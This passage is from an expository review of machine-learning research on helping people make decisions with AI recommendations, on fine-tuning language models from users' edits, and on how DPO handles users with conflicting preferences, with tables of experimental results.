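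To train the model, Guo and colleagues first estimate how the findings and the recommendation together predict the truth. The model's reward in each case depends on how much the findings it lists improve the best available decision. It also earns a reward for listing nothing when no finding would help, and gets none for findings that don't appear in the text.

In a test of the method, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators and tried to match the majority verdict of all annotators. Each person judged 28 conversations, seven with each kind of help.

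| Help in addition to the recommendation | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Findings chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Direct predictions from a trained model | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

The direct predictions contained the most useful information in principle but didn't help people at all. Perhaps participants couldn't tell when to believe the predictions, whereas they could compare a finding with the conversation in front of them. This is also a reason to doubt that readers in Shu and colleagues' experiment would have followed a plain verdict.

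This experiment treated other people's majority opinion as the truth, so higher accuracy means closer agreement with the average annotator, not necessarily a better decision about safety. In the medical task, two doctors reviewed a handful of cases and found most of the listed findings relevant, but one noticed that the model had left out a patient's history of heart problems. The method also filters out rare findings to reduce noise, which could be dangerous for patients with unusual conditions.

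ComplLLM supplies information that a recommendation lacks, whether or not a particular person already knows it. Its formula assumes someone who makes the best possible use of the information, while Shu and colleagues' simulator predicts what real people do with it. A designer who cares about the team's payoff would want both. The findings also lose value as users learn to spot them, so Guo and colleagues suggest updating the estimates from time to time.

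### Learning from users' edits

All of these methods need somebody to design a payoff or run a study. A writing assistant produces feedback without either, because users correct its drafts before sending them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single edit can provide three kinds of feedback. The edited text is an example to imitate. The draft and the edited text form a preference pair, with the edited text preferred. The size of the edit measures how much work the draft left for the user.

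Training a model to imitate the edited text assumes that the text is good enough to copy. Using the edit to form a preference pair assumes only that it improved the original, which is safer when users fix one problem and leave the rest.

Misra and colleagues tested this with language models as users. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about style, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A "strong" user edited the text to satisfy all of them, and a "weak" user picked only some each time. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B learned from one kind of user, then wrote 200 texts for a strong user. The table shows how much editing their drafts needed on average, relative to draft length.

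| Training method | Summaries, trained on strong | Summaries, trained on weak | Emails, trained on strong | Emails, trained on weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

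On summaries, imitating a weak user's edits barely helped, while imitating a strong user's edits nearly halved the work. On emails, DPO's results depended much less on the kind of user, but on summaries, DPO with a strong user's edits did worse than no training. Combining imitation with DPO worked very well on summaries, even with partial edits.

The method in the last row tries each trained model in turn and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. It never did best, but it avoided the worst failures. The main patterns held when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time, but no people took part in these experiments.

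Edits come closer to user utility than most labels do, because people make them for their own purposes. But the size of an edit mainly reflects effort ($e$), not the loss from a mistake ($w$). Changing "100 mg" to "10 mg" alters one word, while rewriting a greeting might alter ten. If designers measured quality by edit size, training would give the greeting more weight than the dose.

Edits also reveal only the mistakes that users notice. A draft that the user sends unchanged may be perfect or may contain an error the user missed. As a preference pair, it has the same text on both sides, so it gives DPO no training signal. Feedback after the outcome, as in the simulated shop, could reveal some of these errors.

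### When users want different things

Edits and votes from many people usually end up in one dataset with no record of who gave which. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) examine what a single model can learn from such data. They argue that the model should maximise average reward across user types, but show that DPO optimises a different objective.

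In one of their examples, three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but with Bradley-Terry preferences they win about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks them first. Given enough data, DPO orders answers by how often each beats the alternatives in the dataset, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. A group that cares very strongly about an answer has about as much influence on this count as a group that cares moderately.

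The count also depends on which alternatives the designers included. In another example, raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. This reversal occurs even if the model can represent any ranking and has unlimited data, whereas the similar reversal in the earlier three-answer example by Gopalan and colleagues occurred in a model too limited to represent the true rewards.

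To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys of the American public. They estimated rewards for different political groups, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The ranking of options could change on 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top choice on 136. The surveys measure opinions on subjects like electric cars, not ratings of AI answers, but the results suggest that real disagreements are often large enough to cause the problem.

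Collecting more anonymous pairs wouldn't reveal which answer has the higher average reward across users. Suppose 53% of votes favour a direct answer over a cautious one. Everyone may be nearly indifferent, with the direct answer's reward only 0.12 higher. Or the direct answer's reward may be 2 higher for 60% of users, while the cautious answer's is 6 higher for the other 40%. Both populations produce the same votes, but the direct answer has the higher average reward in the first, while in the second its average is 1.2 lower than the cautious answer's. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous pairs alone.

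Knowing which labels came from the same person helps distinguish the two populations. If each person judged the same pair twice, their two answers would match about half the time in the nearly indifferent population and about 87% of the time in the divided one. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much people disagree and add a correction to DPO. The correction is approximate, but it moved the model closer to the best policy in a small artificial test.

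With a label from every type of user on every pair, an exact method exists. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. For two users whose preferences for $y_2$ over $y_1$ have strengths $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{both prefer } y_2)}{P(\text{both prefer } y_1)} = e^{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}$$

so unanimous votes reveal the sum of the strengths, and hence the average. The drawback is waste. If five types of user represent the divided population above, they would all agree in only about one round of voting in 600. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every disagreement.

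In a test on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user who preferred answers of different lengths, the trained model's implicit reward agreed with the true average on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. A less wasteful alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and relabel the pairs before running DPO. This takes more computation and still requires knowing which type each user belongs to.

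In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis try to discover the types from the data. They show that pairwise choices aren't enough for this, but rankings of three or more answers are. The third option is another answer to rank, not a "no preference" button.

Full rankings can reveal differences between populations of users that pairwise votes miss. Suppose half of all users rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pairwise vote is then split evenly, just as it would be if all six possible rankings were equally common. Full rankings distinguish the two populations because nobody in the first puts Y at the top.

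After finding the types, Chidambaram and colleagues train a model for each and combine them into one, using minimax regret to treat the groups fairly. A group's regret is how much it loses by using the shared model instead of the best model for that group. In the summary example, always writing long summaries gives people who prefer short ones a regret of 4. Medium summaries reduce the largest regret to 3. Writing short summaries half the time and long ones the other half reduces it to 2 and gives the highest possible average reward.

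Minimax regret can still leave some groups worse off than before. The group that slightly prefers medium summaries gets nothing it wants from the half-and-half policy, and would be worse off if the old model had written medium ones. To protect every group, designers would have to separately require that no group's payoff fall below its previous level.

These compromises are necessary only when a model can't tell whom it is serving. Someone who wants short summaries can say so, and a pharmacy can state the penalty for a wrong dose once for all its staff. People don't always describe their preferences accurately, so designers would still need to check what they say against later choices and results. But even a rough statement of the stakes gives the model information that no method can recover from anonymous pairs.
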